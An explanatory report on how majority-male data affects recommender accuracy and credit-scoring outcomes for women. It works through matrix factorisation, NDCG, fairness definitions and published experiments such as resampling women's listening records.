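# Gender bias in recommendation algorithms and credit scoring: how majority-male data affects outcomes for women

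## How recommenders and credit scores work, and what counts as a gender gap

A recommender system ranks items, such as films, songs, jobs or videos, by predicting what a user will choose or like. A credit-scoring model estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default, or fail to repay as agreed. Both rely on records of past behavior, such as which films people rated highly or which loans they paid back. Men outnumber women in many of these records, in some by about three to one.

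The imbalance could matter because developers fit such models by minimising the average error over all the records, and when most records come from men, men's behaviour makes up most of that average. Melchiorre, Rekabsaz and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating gender fairness of recommendation algorithms in the music domain*, call a skewed mix of users "population bias". They worry that a model will capture the majority's habits better and so serve the majority better. A woman might then get songs that suit her less well, or a loan priced for a risk found mostly among men. Neither outcome is inevitable, and a gap between women and men can have causes other than how many of each are in the data. Men are also not the majority everywhere. Melchiorre and colleagues mention Pinterest as a site that women use more.

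### Predicting a rating from other people's ratings

Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, distinguish two ways of recommending. Content filtering needs a description of every item; for the radio service Pandora, trained analysts scored songs on hundreds of musical characteristics. Collaborative filtering needs no descriptions, because it works from the recorded choices of many users. Take five invented viewers and their star ratings, with two blanks to fill:

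| Viewer | *Lethal Weapon* | *Independence Day* | *Sense and Sensibility* | *Braveheart* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Lee | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Max | 5 | 5 | 1 | ? |
| Noa | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Sam | 2 | 1 | 4 | ? |

A nearest-neighbour method predicts a missing rating from the ratings of similar viewers. A simple measure of the distance between two people is the sum of the differences between their ratings. Over the first three films, Max is 1 star away from Kim, 2 from Lee and 11 from Noa. Averaging Kim's and Lee's ratings of *Braveheart* gives Max a predicted rating of 4.5 stars. Sam's closest neighbour is Noa, 3 stars away, but the next closest is Lee, 8 stars away, whose tastes are nearly opposite to Sam's. The average of Noa's 2 and Lee's 4 is 3, which is too high if Sam shares Noa's tastes. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022)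 describes using a weighted average instead. With weights of 1/3 for Noa and 1/8 for Lee, the prediction drops to about 2.5.

Sam gets worse predictions than Max because the table has fewer people like Sam, not because Sam is harder to predict. If most viewers with Sam's tastes were women, women would get worse predictions even though the software has no record of anyone's gender.

Sam gets a better prediction if the method compares films instead of people. The ratings for *Braveheart* are most similar to those for *Lethal Weapon*. Sam gave *Lethal Weapon* 2 stars, so the prediction for *Braveheart* is 2. How much a minority loses therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the data.

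Koren and colleagues used matrix factorisation heavily in their winning entries for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The method gives each film and each user a short list of numbers, say 20 to 100, instead of using neighbours. Each number in a film's list measures how much of some quality the film has, and the matching number in a user's list measures how much the user likes that quality. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products (the dot product) gives the part of the prediction that reflects personal taste.

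The rest of the prediction comes from averages. In Koren and colleagues' example, films average 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more, and a critical viewer named Joe gives 0.3 less than other people. The starting estimate is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9. Suppose the list for *Titanic* is (0.5, −0.2) and Joe's is (1.0, 0.5). The dot product is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, which raises the prediction to 4.3 stars.

Nobody picks these numbers by hand. In one common procedure the computer takes each known rating in turn, works out how far off the prediction is, and shifts the user's list and the film's list slightly to shrink the error. After many passes it has approximately minimised this sum over all the known ratings:

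Σ (rᵤᵢ − μ − bᵢ − bᵤ − qᵢ·pᵤ)² + λ(‖qᵢ‖² + ‖pᵤ‖² + bᵢ² + bᵤ²)

Here rᵤᵢ is the rating that user u gave film i, μ is the overall average rating, bᵢ and bᵤ are how far the film's and the user's ratings tend to differ from that average, and qᵢ and pᵤ are the two lists. The constant λ sets the penalty on large numbers, which stops the model from fitting every quirk in the data.

Each rating adds one term to the sum of errors that the model minimizes, so if men gave three-quarters of the ratings, they account for three-quarters of the terms. The model fits a woman's own list of numbers directly to her ratings, but her predictions also depend on the films' lists, which it fits to everyone's ratings. Because each list has a limited length, the model fills it with the qualities that explain the most ratings.

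The lists of numbers can reflect gender even when nobody supplies it. When Koren and colleagues factorised the Netflix ratings, one of the two strongest dimensions ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or adolescent audience (*Half Baked*, *Freddy vs. Jason*) to dramas and comedies with serious undertones and strong female leads (*Sophie's Choice*, *Moonstruck*). A developer can also add gender explicitly, as an extra list of numbers for each group.

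Music services often have records of plays but no star ratings. Melchiorre and colleagues entered a 1 if a user had listened to a track and a 0 if not. A 0 may mean that the user dislikes the track or has never come across it, and the data don't show which.

### Scoring a ranked list

Recommenders show users a list, so researchers score the list. They hide some of the items a user chose, have the recommender produce a ranking, and check how near the top the hidden items appear. Melchiorre and colleagues gave the recommender 80% of each test user's tracks and hid the other 20%.

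The usual score is NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which runs from 0 to 1. A hidden item at rank r scores 1/log₂(r + 1) points, which is 1 point at rank 1, 0.631 at rank 2 and 0.5 at rank 3. If a user has two hidden items and they appear at ranks 1 and 3, they score 1.5 points in total. A perfect list would put them at ranks 1 and 2, for 1.631 points, so the NDCG is 1.5 / 1.631 = 0.92. If they appeared at ranks 9 and 10, it would be 0.36.

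Real scores are far lower because the recommender has to find a few tracks among many thousands. The best of the six algorithms that Melchiorre and colleagues tested averaged 0.364 for the top ten recommendations, while giving everyone the same list of the most popular tracks averaged 0.046. A difference of 0.02 between two groups would be about 5% of 0.364 but more than 40% of 0.046.

NDCG gives credit only for things the user went on to choose, so a song that she would have loved but never heard counts as a miss. It also gives fewer points for items lower in the list, which assumes that people look at the top more than the bottom. Ekstrand and colleagues call this kind of assumption a browsing model.

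The accuracy gap is the average score for men minus the average score for women. If men average 0.30 and women 0.28, the gap is 0.02. A negative gap means women get better recommendations. Melchiorre and colleagues use the absolute value of this gap, which they call RecGap. Each average covers only one gender, so a large number of men does not by itself produce a gap.

Another measure compares men's share of users with their share of the total NDCG score. In one illustration, men are 80% of users but receive 85% of the total score. The average man's score is then about 1.4 times the average woman's, and the algorithm has made an existing imbalance larger.

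Chance can produce a small gap too. Melchiorre and colleagues count a difference as real only if a statistical test shows that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 1 time in 100. Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson apply the same threshold to NDCG scores by gender in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021). With thousands of users, though, even a gap too small for anyone to notice can pass such a test, so studies need to report the size of the gap as well.

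### From a loan application to a decision and a price

A credit model starts from what the lender knows about an applicant, such as income, assets, debts, occupation, payment history and the size of the loan. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2024) describes the usual design. The model uses these facts to estimate the probability that the applicant will repay, and the lender approves everyone above a cut-off. The probability of default is one minus the probability of repaying.

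Logistic regression is a common model. It gives each fact about an applicant a weight, adds up the weighted facts to get a total z, and converts z into a probability of default with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A total of −2.2 gives a risk of 10%. If a missed payment adds 0.7, the total becomes −1.5 and the risk rises to 18%. With a cut-off at 15%, the missed payment turns an approval into a refusal. The lender sets the weights so that the predicted risks fit the defaults in its past loans, but it has no outcomes for the people it turned away.

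The estimated risk of default can also determine the interest rate. If a lender loses the whole amount when a one-year loan defaults, and its other costs are ignored, it must charge interest of p/(1 − p) to break even at a default probability of p. That is 11.1% for a risk of 10% and 6.4% for a risk of 6%. Actual rates differ because lenders recover something from most defaults. But a woman whose risk the model overstates can still be approved for a loan and overpay for it.

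How would one tell whether such a model is fair to women? Hurlin and colleagues count more than twenty definitions of fairness in the machine-learning literature, with no agreement on which is best. The ones that matter most for gender and credit are these:

- Equal approval rates, or statistical parity. The lender approves the same share of women as of men.
- Equal approval rates among people who would repay, or equal opportunity. A woman who would repay has the same chance of getting the loan as a man who would repay.
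- Calibration, which is agreement between predicted and observed rates. Of the women given a 10% risk, 10% default, and the same goes for the men.

A model can meet one of these and fail another. Imagine 100 men and 100 women, half of each with steady incomes and half with irregular ones. Women default less often than men with the same kind of income. The lender has a gender-blind model, which does not use gender as an input, fitted to past loans made almost entirely to men. A gender-aware model does use gender. The lender approves anyone whose predicted risk of default is below 20%.

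| Borrowers | Would default | Gender-blind model | Gender-aware model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 men, steady income | 5 (10%) | 10%: approve | 10%: approve |
| 50 men, irregular income | 15 (30%) | 30%: refuse | 30%: refuse |
| 50 women, steady income | 3 (6%) | 10%: approve | 6%: approve |
| 50 women, irregular income | 9 (18%) | 30%: refuse | 18%: approve |

The gender-blind model approves men and women at the same rate, 50%. But it is badly calibrated for women, predicting 20 defaults among them when only 12 would occur. Women with steady incomes are charged for a 10% risk of default when their true risk is 6%, and women with irregular incomes are refused loans although their true risk is below the cut-off. Equal opportunity almost holds, since the lender approves 45 of the 80 men who would repay (56%) and 47 of the 88 women who would (53%). In a real sample of that size, a three-point difference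 could easily be due to chance, which is why Hurlin and colleagues propose formal tests.

The gender-aware model is perfectly calibrated, but with it the lender approves all the women and half the men. Among people who would repay, the lender approves 100% of women and 56% of men, so men now fare worse by both approval standards.

Hurlin and colleagues point out that some definitions of fairness are mathematically incompatible, so no way of fitting a model can satisfy them all. They also note that an equal-treatment rule can hurt the group it should protect. In their car insurance example, women are less likely to have severe accidents, so charging men and women with the same driving history the same price makes women pay more than their risk warrants. Requiring equal approval rates for loans can also do harm. If a lender equalizes the rates by approving people who cannot repay, defaulting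 may hurt those borrowers more than being refused would have.

Calibration also has a weakness as a standard. Hurlin and colleagues discuss a closely related standard, sufficiency, which requires that women and men with the same score repay equally often. They do not consider it a strict test of fairness, because most machine-learning models are designed to meet it and a gender-blind model can do so if its other inputs allow a good guess at gender. Inputs that carry information about gender are called proxies. Calibration does, however, directly measure whether women's risk estimates are too high, a problem that equal approval rates can hide, as they do in the table.

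### What the public datasets contain

Researchers can measure an accuracy gap only if their data includes users' gender, and few public datasets do. Much of the research uses one dataset of film ratings and two of music listening.

| Dataset | Users | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M (films) | 6,040 | 4,331 (71.7%) | 1,709 (28.3%) |
| Last.fm 360K (music) | 358,868 | 67% | 24% (9% unstated) |
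| LFM-2b (music), all users labelled as men or women | 55,771 | 39,969 (71.7%) | 15,802 (28.3%) |
| LFM-2b, part used for experiments | 19,972 | 15,557 (77.9%) | 4,415 (22.1%) |

Women account for an even smaller share of activity than of users. In MovieLens 1M, they gave 246,440 of the 1,000,209 ratings (24.6%), according to *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020). In the gender-labelled part of LFM-2b, men account for 78.9% of listening.

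The two rows for LFM-2b differ because Melchiorre and colleagues could not run their experiments on the full dataset. They kept the last five years of listening, dropped tracks that a user had played only once, required at least five tracks per user and five users per track, and then drew 100,000 tracks at random. Men made up a larger share of the remaining users than of the original group.

All of these datasets are old. GroupLens' *MovieLens 1M Dataset* (2003) is still a standard benchmark, partly because the much larger MovieLens file that GroupLens (2015) released later contains no demographic information. Last.fm 360K dates from around 2010, and the sample profile in Universitat Pompeu Fabra's description belongs to a listener who joined in 2008. The listening records in LFM-2b run from 2005 to 2020, but new researchers cannot get them because, according to Johannes Kepler University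 Linz's *LFM-2b Dataset* page, the download has ended "due to license issues". A gap found in these files is stronger evidence of how an algorithm behaves on lopsided data than of how a streaming service treats its customers today.

The gender labels are also crude. MovieLens users volunteered their own, and nobody checked them. The studies treat gender as binary, and both Melchiorre and colleagues and Neophytou and colleagues say they do so because of the data, not because they think gender is binary. The raw LFM-2b file did have a code for "neutral", according to Johannes Kepler University Linz, but the experiments compare only women and men. Accuracy gaps calculated this way exclude people who are outside those two categories or who left the field empty.

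Credit researchers have less data. Most lenders keep their application and repayment records private, so a study usually relies on a small public sample or on data that a single lender agrees to share, and one lender's customers may differ considerably from another's.

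## Fewer women in the training data: the effect on recommendation accuracy

Training a recommender means reducing its total error, and a small improvement for many men can reduce the total more than a large improvement for a few women. For example, a model might be trained on 78 men and 22 women who each supply the same number of records, and have room in its lists for one more quality. Quality A would cut each man's error by 1 point, quality B would cut each woman's error by 3 points, and neither would affect the other group. Adding A removes 78 points of error and adding B removes 66, so the model adds A. It would add B only if B helped each woman more than about 3.5 times as much as A helps each man.

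The users in the LFM-2b experiments are 78% men and 22% women, and the women also have fewer records each. Melchiorre and colleagues count an average of 153 tracks per man and 101 per woman, so men supply about 84% of the user–track pairs. If every pair has the same weight in training, an improvement for women has to be 5.3 times as large per record as one for men to have the same total effect, which is more than the split in users alone would require.

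### Too little weight, or too few records

Suppose men give 78% of the ratings, men would give a song 3 stars on average and women 4, and the model predicts the same rating for everyone. The squared error is smallest at the overall average, 0.78 × 3 + 0.22 × 4 = 3.22 stars. Predictions are off by 0.22 stars for men and 0.78 for women. More generally, if men give a share w of the ratings and the two groups' average ratings differ by d, the error is (1 − w)d for men and wd for women, so the error for women is larger by (2w − 1)d.

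If men and women like the same things, d is zero and so is that difference. A service whose users were 95% male could then serve women just as well as men.

The difference also disappears if the model is flexible enough to fit both groups. Matrix factorisation gives each user a list of numbers, so it doesn't have to predict 3.22 stars for everyone. If some quality separates listeners who like the song from listeners who don't, the model can predict 4 stars for most women and 3 for most men without making either group's predictions less accurate. It bases these predictions on listening habits, so a woman who shares the typical man's taste correctly gets the lower one. There is a trade-off between the groups' accuracy only when the lists are short, or when the penalty on large numbers (the λ in the training formula) outweighs the benefit of a quality that explains few records.

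A flexible model needs enough records to fit. In the LFM-2b experiments, the average track has about 24 male listeners and four or five female ones. If individual ratings varied by about one star, an average over 24 men would typically be off by 0.2 stars, and an average over four or five women by nearly 0.5.

In their 2022 survey of fairness research, Ekstrand and colleagues list two separate causes of less accurate recommendations for a minority. A system may have too few records to learn what the minority wants, or it may apply to everyone a model of relevance that suits the majority. Giving women's records more weight helps if the model mainly fits men's tastes, but it doesn't fix a shortage of records.

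Developers can also favor men without changing the training formula if they choose the model with the best average score. Suppose model A scores 0.31 for men and 0.25 for women, and model B scores 0.30 and 0.28. If 78% of users are men, A averages 0.297 and B 0.296. Developers would choose A, although B's score is only 0.01 lower for men and is 0.03 higher for women. Ekstrand and Pera (2017) raised this objection to standard evaluations in *The Demographics of Cool* and also computed averages that give equal weight to each group instead of each user. By that measure, B would average 0.29 and A 0.28.

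### Early tests on films and music

Schedl, Hauger and colleagues found in 2015 that the accuracy of simple music recommenders differed substantially by gender, age and country, according to Melchiorre and colleagues. Ekstrand and Pera tested a most-popular list, two nearest-neighbour methods and matrix factorisation, in several variants, on film data from MovieLens 1M and music data from Last.fm. Results were broadly similar across groups, though several algorithms were moderately more accurate for the dominant ones.

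Ekstrand and Pera then changed how they chose the hidden test items, to stop popular items from dominating the score. Several smaller groups, especially age groups, now had substantially higher accuracy than the larger ones. Which group scores higher can therefore depend on how researchers build the test, and they leave open which version is closer to what users experience.

Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018) followed this up in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* with a systematic comparison on the same two kinds of data. In both, they found that accuracy differed between demographic groups, and the differences followed group size "sometimes, but not always".

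*Investigating Potential Factors Associated with Gender Discrimination in Collaborative Recommender Systems* (2020) reports that women on average got less accurate film recommendations than men. The direction is less clear for music, because Neophytou and colleagues, who set out to reproduce the 2018 results, describe those results in two ways. Their abstract mentions gender differences in both the film dataset (MovieLens) and the music dataset (Last.fm), but the body of their paper mentions gender differences only for MovieLens and age differences for Last.fm.

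The 2018 team also tested whether the amount of data was responsible. One way to do this is downsampling, or discarding records from the larger group until the groups match. The 2022 survey, whose first author also led the 2018 study, reports that the availability of training data had a significant effect on the gaps, while the length of users' profiles did not explain them. This is the most direct evidence from the early work that the amount of data matters. However, downsampling both reduces men's weight in training and leaves the model with less information about men's tastes, so either could cause a change in the gap.

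Neophytou and colleagues used a different algorithm, a matrix factorisation method called alternating least squares (ALS). Men got better recommendations than women in both datasets, Last.fm and MovieLens, when accuracy was measured by NDCG. But the difference was absent from both of the other measures they tried on Last.fm, and from one of the two on MovieLens.

Neophytou and colleagues' results for other groups also help test whether women get less accurate recommendations because there are fewer of them in the data. Last.fm users from countries with many users in the data got better recommendations than users from countries with few, as one would expect if group size matters. Grouping countries by GDP instead showed no such trend. Accuracy fell steadily with age even when they divided listeners into seven age groups of about equal size. This does not rule out an effect of group size, because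 the groups span very different age ranges. One covers ages 19 and 20 and the oldest covers everyone from 34 up, so an older listener still has few others of the same age in the data. They also found that how much people used the service, and how popular their choices were, predicted accuracy better than gender did.

### Six algorithms on the same listening records

Melchiorre and colleagues ran the most detailed test. They split their listeners into five equal groups, trained each algorithm on three of them, used the fourth to choose its settings and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until every listener had been in the test group once. Each time, the training data came from about 2,650 women and about 9,330 men, none of whom were in the test group.

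The simplest of the six algorithms recommends the most popular tracks to everyone. ItemKNN, a nearest-neighbour method, recommends tracks that share listeners with the tracks a user has already played. SLIM also uses links between tracks, but learns a weight for each one. ALS and BPR are both matrix factorisation methods. ALS approximates the table of ones and zeros, while BPR is trained to rank each user's played tracks above the unplayed ones. MultiVAE is a neural network that compresses a listening history into a short summary, then estimates from it how likely the user is to play each track.

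These are the NDCG scores for the top ten recommendations:

| Algorithm | Men | Women | Accuracy gap | Gap as a share of men's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 0.378 | 0.315 | 0.063 | 17% |
| ItemKNN | 0.313 | 0.259 | 0.054 | 17% |
| ALS | 0.251 | 0.205 | 0.046 | 18% |
| MultiVAE | 0.197 | 0.173 | 0.024 | 12% |
| BPR | 0.129 | 0.117 | 0.012 | 9% |
| Most popular tracks | 0.045 | 0.049 | −0.004 | −9% |

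All five personalised algorithms performed better for men than for women, and the differences were statistically significant. Men made up 77.9% of the listeners but received 80.8% of the total score with SLIM.

The more accurate algorithms had larger gaps between men's and women's scores. Melchiorre and colleagues conclude that these algorithms score better by improving more for the majority. That is true in absolute terms, but part of the gap's growth reflects higher scores for both groups. Going from ALS to SLIM raises men's average by 51% and women's by 54%, yet the gap grows from 0.046 to 0.063. As a share of men's score, the gap is about the same for the three strongest algorithms. Women also get slightly better recommendations from SLIM, which has the largest gap, than men get from ItemKNN, so a woman would be better off with SLIM than with ItemKNN despite the larger gap.

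The most-popular list doesn't fit the head-count explanation well. Men account for most of the listening that determines which tracks are on it, yet it is slightly more accurate for women. The difference in NDCG is small enough to be due to chance, but the difference in recall, the share of hidden tracks that the list contains, is too large to be chance (0.041 for men and 0.051 for women). Melchiorre and colleagues attribute this to women listening to tracks that are slightly more popular.

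Majority-male data may make a gap in accuracy more likely, but it doesn't determine how large the gap is. ALS and BPR are both matrix factorisation algorithms and learned from the same majority-male data, yet the gap is 18% of men's score for one and 9% for the other. *The Impact of Popularity Bias on Fairness and Calibration in Recommendation* (2019) compares how well several algorithms' film recommendations reflected the mix of tastes in MovieLens users' own profiles. Most did this worse for women, and the paper gives the larger number of men as one possible reason. However, SVD++ produced almost equal results for women and men from the same data.

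The gap also depends on the length of the recommendation list. With SLIM, it is 0.073 for the top five recommendations, 0.063 for the top ten and 0.028 for the top fifty. At fifty, MultiVAE has no significant gap and BPR's is reversed, at 0.118 for men and 0.122 for women. Women also match or beat men on recall at that length with four of the five personalised algorithms, if differences of up to 0.002 count as a match. Men's longer histories contribute to this pattern because they leave about 31 hidden tracks for a short list to hit, compared with 20 for women. The larger gap would still affect listeners who play only the first few suggestions, and Last.fm showed ten by default.

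In the same study, SLIM's top-ten lists for men together included 10% of all the tracks, while its lists for women included only 4.5%. There were 3.5 times as many men's lists, and more lists will cover more tracks even if each list is equally varied, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that women see a narrower range of music. The variety of artists within each list was nearly identical for women and men.

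Melchiorre and colleagues repeated the experiment on an older and larger set of Last.fm records, in which women were 28% of listeners instead of 22%. The gaps were smaller:

| Algorithm | Gap with 22% women | Gap with 28% women |
|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 0.063 | 0.035 |
| ItemKNN | 0.054 | 0.034 |
| ALS | 0.046 | 0.024 |
| MultiVAE | 0.024 | 0.010 |
| BPR | 0.012 | 0.003 |

The smaller gaps in the older set fit the idea that having more women in the data improves recommendations for women, but comparing two datasets can't settle whether the number of women is the cause. The older set has 14,143 women, more than three times as many as the newer one, which would help with both a shortage of women's records and their low weight in training. But women's histories are also longer relative to men's in the older set (80% as long, against 66% in the newer one), and this alone could account for some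 of the change. Women's own scores are lower in the older set with four of the five algorithms (0.302 against 0.315 for SLIM) and only slightly higher with ItemKNN (0.264 against 0.259). The gaps are smaller there mainly because men's scores are lower.

### Does copying women's records close the gap?

A better test is to change the balance within one dataset, as Melchiorre and colleagues did by resampling. In each round, they duplicated the complete listening histories of randomly chosen women until the training data had as many women's histories as men's. Each woman appeared about 3.5 times on average. They did not resample the test data. If women get worse recommendations because their records carry too little weight in training, resampling should improve their recommendations.

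| Algorithm | Men, before and after | Women, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 0.378 → 0.372 | 0.315 → 0.312 | 0.063 → 0.060 |
| ItemKNN | 0.313 → 0.304 | 0.259 → 0.250 | 0.054 → 0.054 |
| ALS | 0.251 → 0.248 | 0.205 → 0.204 | 0.046 → 0.044 |
| MultiVAE | 0.197 → 0.188 | 0.173 → 0.166 | 0.024 → 0.023 |
| BPR | 0.129 → 0.124 | 0.117 → 0.116 | 0.012 → 0.008 |
| Most popular tracks | 0.045 → 0.044 | 0.049 → 0.051 | −0.004 → −0.007 |

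It had little effect on SLIM, whose gender gap in accuracy shrank by about 5%, and none on ItemKNN. BPR's gap fell by a third, enough that it was no longer statistically significant.

Melchiorre and colleagues describe the result as a marginal improvement in fairness, which is true of the gaps between men's and women's scores. But women's scores fell slightly with every personalised algorithm, and where the gap narrowed, it narrowed because men's scores fell further. Only the most-popular list got better for women, who now had more influence over which tracks were on it.

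This is fairly strong evidence against unequal weight as the main cause. Copying cut men's share of the user–track pairs from about 84% to about 60%. (It stayed above 50% because men have longer histories.) If the model had served women poorly because their data carried too little weight, a shift this large should have noticeably improved their recommendations.

If duplicating women's records in the training data doesn't make recommendations more accurate for women, that is only weak evidence against a shortage of women's records as the cause, because a copy contains no new information. Suppose five women in the training data played one track, and three of them also played another. The best estimate is that 60% of women who play the first track will play the second, but with only five women the true figure could easily be 40% or 80%. If every woman appears four times, the count becomes 12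 out of 20, but the estimate is still 60% and no more reliable. Data from 20 different women would have halved the typical error.

Copying women's data can even do some harm. A model that gives more weight to patterns that more users share will treat five women's habits as if 20 people shared them, so it may learn their quirks as well as their tastes. This could be why women's scores fell.

Even in the balanced version of the experiment, men's scores had most of the influence on each algorithm's settings, such as the length of its lists of numbers. Melchiorre and colleagues chose the settings with the highest average NDCG on a group of listeners they had set aside. They did not resample this group, so about 78% of it was still male.

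This result may be consistent with the 2018 study, in which the amount of training data did affect the gaps. Discarding men's records leaves as few men as women in the data, while copying women's records adds no new women. If the gap depends on how many different men and women are in the data, discarding records should change it and copying them should not, which is roughly what happened. This is only a plausible explanation, because the studies used different algorithms and partly different data.

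A cleaner experiment would keep the same 2,650 women in the training data and vary only the number of men, say from 2,650 to 9,330. If women's scores fell as men were added, the men's records would be making the model worse at learning women's tastes. But women's scores might well rise, since many men and women like the same music and every extra listener helps the model learn which tracks go together. Both groups would then benefit, men more than women. The gap would grow in either case, but women would be worse off only if their own scores fell.

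### Newer models

Most of the algorithms in these studies are more than a decade old. Wang and Ge (2026), in *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, give figures for two more recent designs. Their subject is how an attacker could use fake accounts to make a recommender less fair, but they first measured each system before any attack. NCF (neural collaborative filtering) combines matrix factorisation with a neural network. LightGCN treats the data as a network that links users to the items they chose, and passes information along the links. The scores are NDCG for the top fifty recommendations, multiplied by 100:

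| Data | Model | Men | Women | Gap as a share of men's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M (72% men) | NCF | 5.25 | 5.16 | 2% |
| MovieLens 1M (72% men) | LightGCN | 6.06 | 5.87 | 3% |
| Last.fm, small sample (54% men, 37% women) | NCF | 24.64 | 24.44 | 1% |
| Last.fm, small sample (54% men, 37% women) | LightGCN | 26.01 | 23.86 | 8% |

Men score higher in all four comparisons, but by far less than the 17% for SLIM. These smaller gaps don't show that newer models are fairer, because Wang and Ge scored lists of fifty, and at that length the gaps in Melchiorre and colleagues' study were also small: about 10% of men's score for ItemKNN, 9% for SLIM and ALS, 1% for MultiVAE and −3% for BPR. The newer models' gaps fall within that range. The tests also differ, since Wang and Ge hid each user's most recent choices and Melchiorre and colleagues hid a random selection.

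LightGCN's gap is larger on the Last.fm sample, where men are only a slight majority, than on MovieLens, where they outnumber women by more than two to one. This is only weak evidence against head count as the main cause, because the Last.fm sample has just 319 men and 220 women. If individual scores in that sample typically vary by 20 points, which is a guess, chance alone would commonly produce a gap of nearly 2 points between men and women. The gaps there are 2.15 points for LightGCN and 0.20 for NCF, so neither is good evidence of a real difference.

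The size of the gender gap also depends heavily on the choice of score. Precision is the share of recommended items that the user went on to choose. NCF's precision on Last.fm is 10.85% for men and 9.06% for women, a relative gap of 16%, compared with 1% by NDCG. For LightGCN on MovieLens, the gap is 10% by precision and 3% by NDCG. Precision tends to be higher for people with more hidden items to find, so it may partly reflect how active users are. A report of "almost no gender gap" based on a single score may not hold under another.

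Some reports of no gap are unreliable because their gender labels are artificial. In *Analysis of The Impact of Deep Learning-Based Recommendation Algorithms on Demographic Groups*, Niu compared three models on MovieLens 25M and found nearly identical results for men and women. One model's simulated click rate was 55.57% for men and 55.43% for women. But MovieLens 25M doesn't record gender, so Niu generated the labels. The viewing habits of users labeled female therefore have no reason to differ from those of users labeled male, and any model would show almost no gap between the two groups, however badly it served real women.

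## Shorter profiles, less common tastes and popular items

Duplicating women's records barely changed the accuracy gap, so part of the cause may be what each woman's record contains. Recommenders tend to do worse for people who have short profiles (lists of the items they have rated or played), give unusual ratings or like obscure items. These traits affect men's recommendations too, so they can produce a gender gap only if they are more common among women.

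### How a person's own record affects the prediction

Suppose a viewer rates every film one star above its average. In versions of matrix factorisation that apply the penalty λ once per user, the best estimate of her personal adjustment after n ratings is n/(n + λ) stars. With λ = 5, the estimate is 0.5 stars after 5 ratings and 0.9 after 45. Until she has rated a fair number of films, the predictions for her stay close to the average viewer's ratings. Estimating her 20 to 100 taste numbers accurately takes even more ratings than estimating this single adjustment.

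People with long profiles also have more influence on everyone else's recommendations, because many recommenders look for pairs of items that the same people chose. A listener with 10 tracks supplies 45 pairs, and one with 100 tracks supplies 4,950. *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems* (Lesota, Melchiorre and colleagues, 2021) used the same LFM-2b listeners as the resampling experiment. Men had longer profiles on average, and their lengths varied more (a standard deviation of 182 tracks, against 121 for women). That works out to about 28,000 pairs per man and 12,000 per woman. Men supplied 84% of the user–track records but 89% of the pairs.

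Some of those pairs have nothing to do with taste. *Do Similarity Measures Measure Similarity?* (Favier, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service with 100 equally good films, where everyone picks at random. Half the users have a 1% chance of watching any given film, and the other half have a 20% chance. Any two films still share 1.82 times as many viewers as they would if watching one were unrelated to watching the other, because someone who has seen one film is probably a heavy user and so more likely to have seen the other. A method that compares items can wrongly count this overlap as shared taste. The paper does not compare women and men, but heavy users in LFM-2b are disproportionately men.

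Unusual ratings can also make predictions harder because they leave a viewer with few close neighbours. Sam, in the earlier table of five viewers, had only one, so the prediction had to draw on someone with nearly opposite tastes. When men give most of the ratings, film averages are closer to men's opinions than to women's, so women's ratings can look unusual just because there are fewer of them.

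Obscure items are hard to recommend because few people have used them, which leaves little evidence of how they relate to other items. On a service with 20,000 listeners, two tracks with 200 listeners each would share about 2 listeners by chance. If fans of one were twice as likely as other people to play the other, the tracks would share about 4, but that difference could easily be luck. Two tracks with 2,000 listeners each would share about 200 by chance and about 360 with the same link, and random variation would rarely change either number by more than 30.

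A film's measured popularity also depends on the proportions of men and women in the data. If 40% of women and 10% of men in MovieLens 1M rated a film, about 18% of all users would have rated it. If the two percentages were swapped, the figure would be 32%. Women's apparent preference for "less popular" films can therefore result partly from women being outnumbered, and not only from their individual tastes.

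### Profile size and accuracy on MovieLens

*Investigating Potential Factors Associated with Gender Discrimination in Collaborative Recommender Systems* tests some of these explanations on MovieLens 1M. The researchers trained four algorithms on 80% of the ratings and hid the rest. In the training data, men's profiles averaged 139.2 films and women's 115.4. UserKNN works like ItemKNN but compares users instead of films, and SVD++ and ListRankMF are both forms of matrix factorisation. These are the precision scores for ten recommendations:

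| Algorithm | Men | Women | Gap | Gap as a share of men's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserKNN | 0.235 | 0.162 | 0.073 | 31% |
| ItemKNN | 0.242 | 0.175 | 0.067 | 28% |
| ListRankMF | 0.160 | 0.118 | 0.042 | 26% |
| SVD++ | 0.133 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 29% |

Part of this gap comes from how precision is measured. With 20% of ratings hidden, the average man has about 35 hidden films for the recommender to find and the average woman about 29. If precision rose in proportion to the number of hidden films, it would be 17% lower for women than for men even if the recommender ranked films equally well for both. That could account for more than half of the gap, but not all.

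To compare people with similar profiles, the researchers sorted the men by profile size and divided them into 20 groups, then did the same with the women. Precision was higher for groups with larger profiles, among both men and women. With some algorithms, including UserKNN, women still had lower precision than men with profiles of similar size. Each group of women had only about 85 people, so any single comparison is noisy. The heaviest male users also can't be compared with a similar group of women, because the largest average profile was about 400 films among the women's groups and about 700 among the men's.

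They repeated the analysis using how unusual each user's ratings were, measured as the average distance between the user's ratings and the films' averages. The distance averaged 0.808 stars for women and 0.781 for men, a very small difference. Precision was lower for groups with more unusual ratings, but it was still lower for women than for men whose ratings were equally unusual.

The third factor was entropy, a measure of how varied a user's ratings are. It had a correlation of about 0.9 with precision, and the gender gap was widest among users with high entropy. But these results are hard to interpret, because the paper's average entropies, 4.174 for men and 3.995 for women, can't come from its formula, which gives at most 2.32 when there are five possible ratings.

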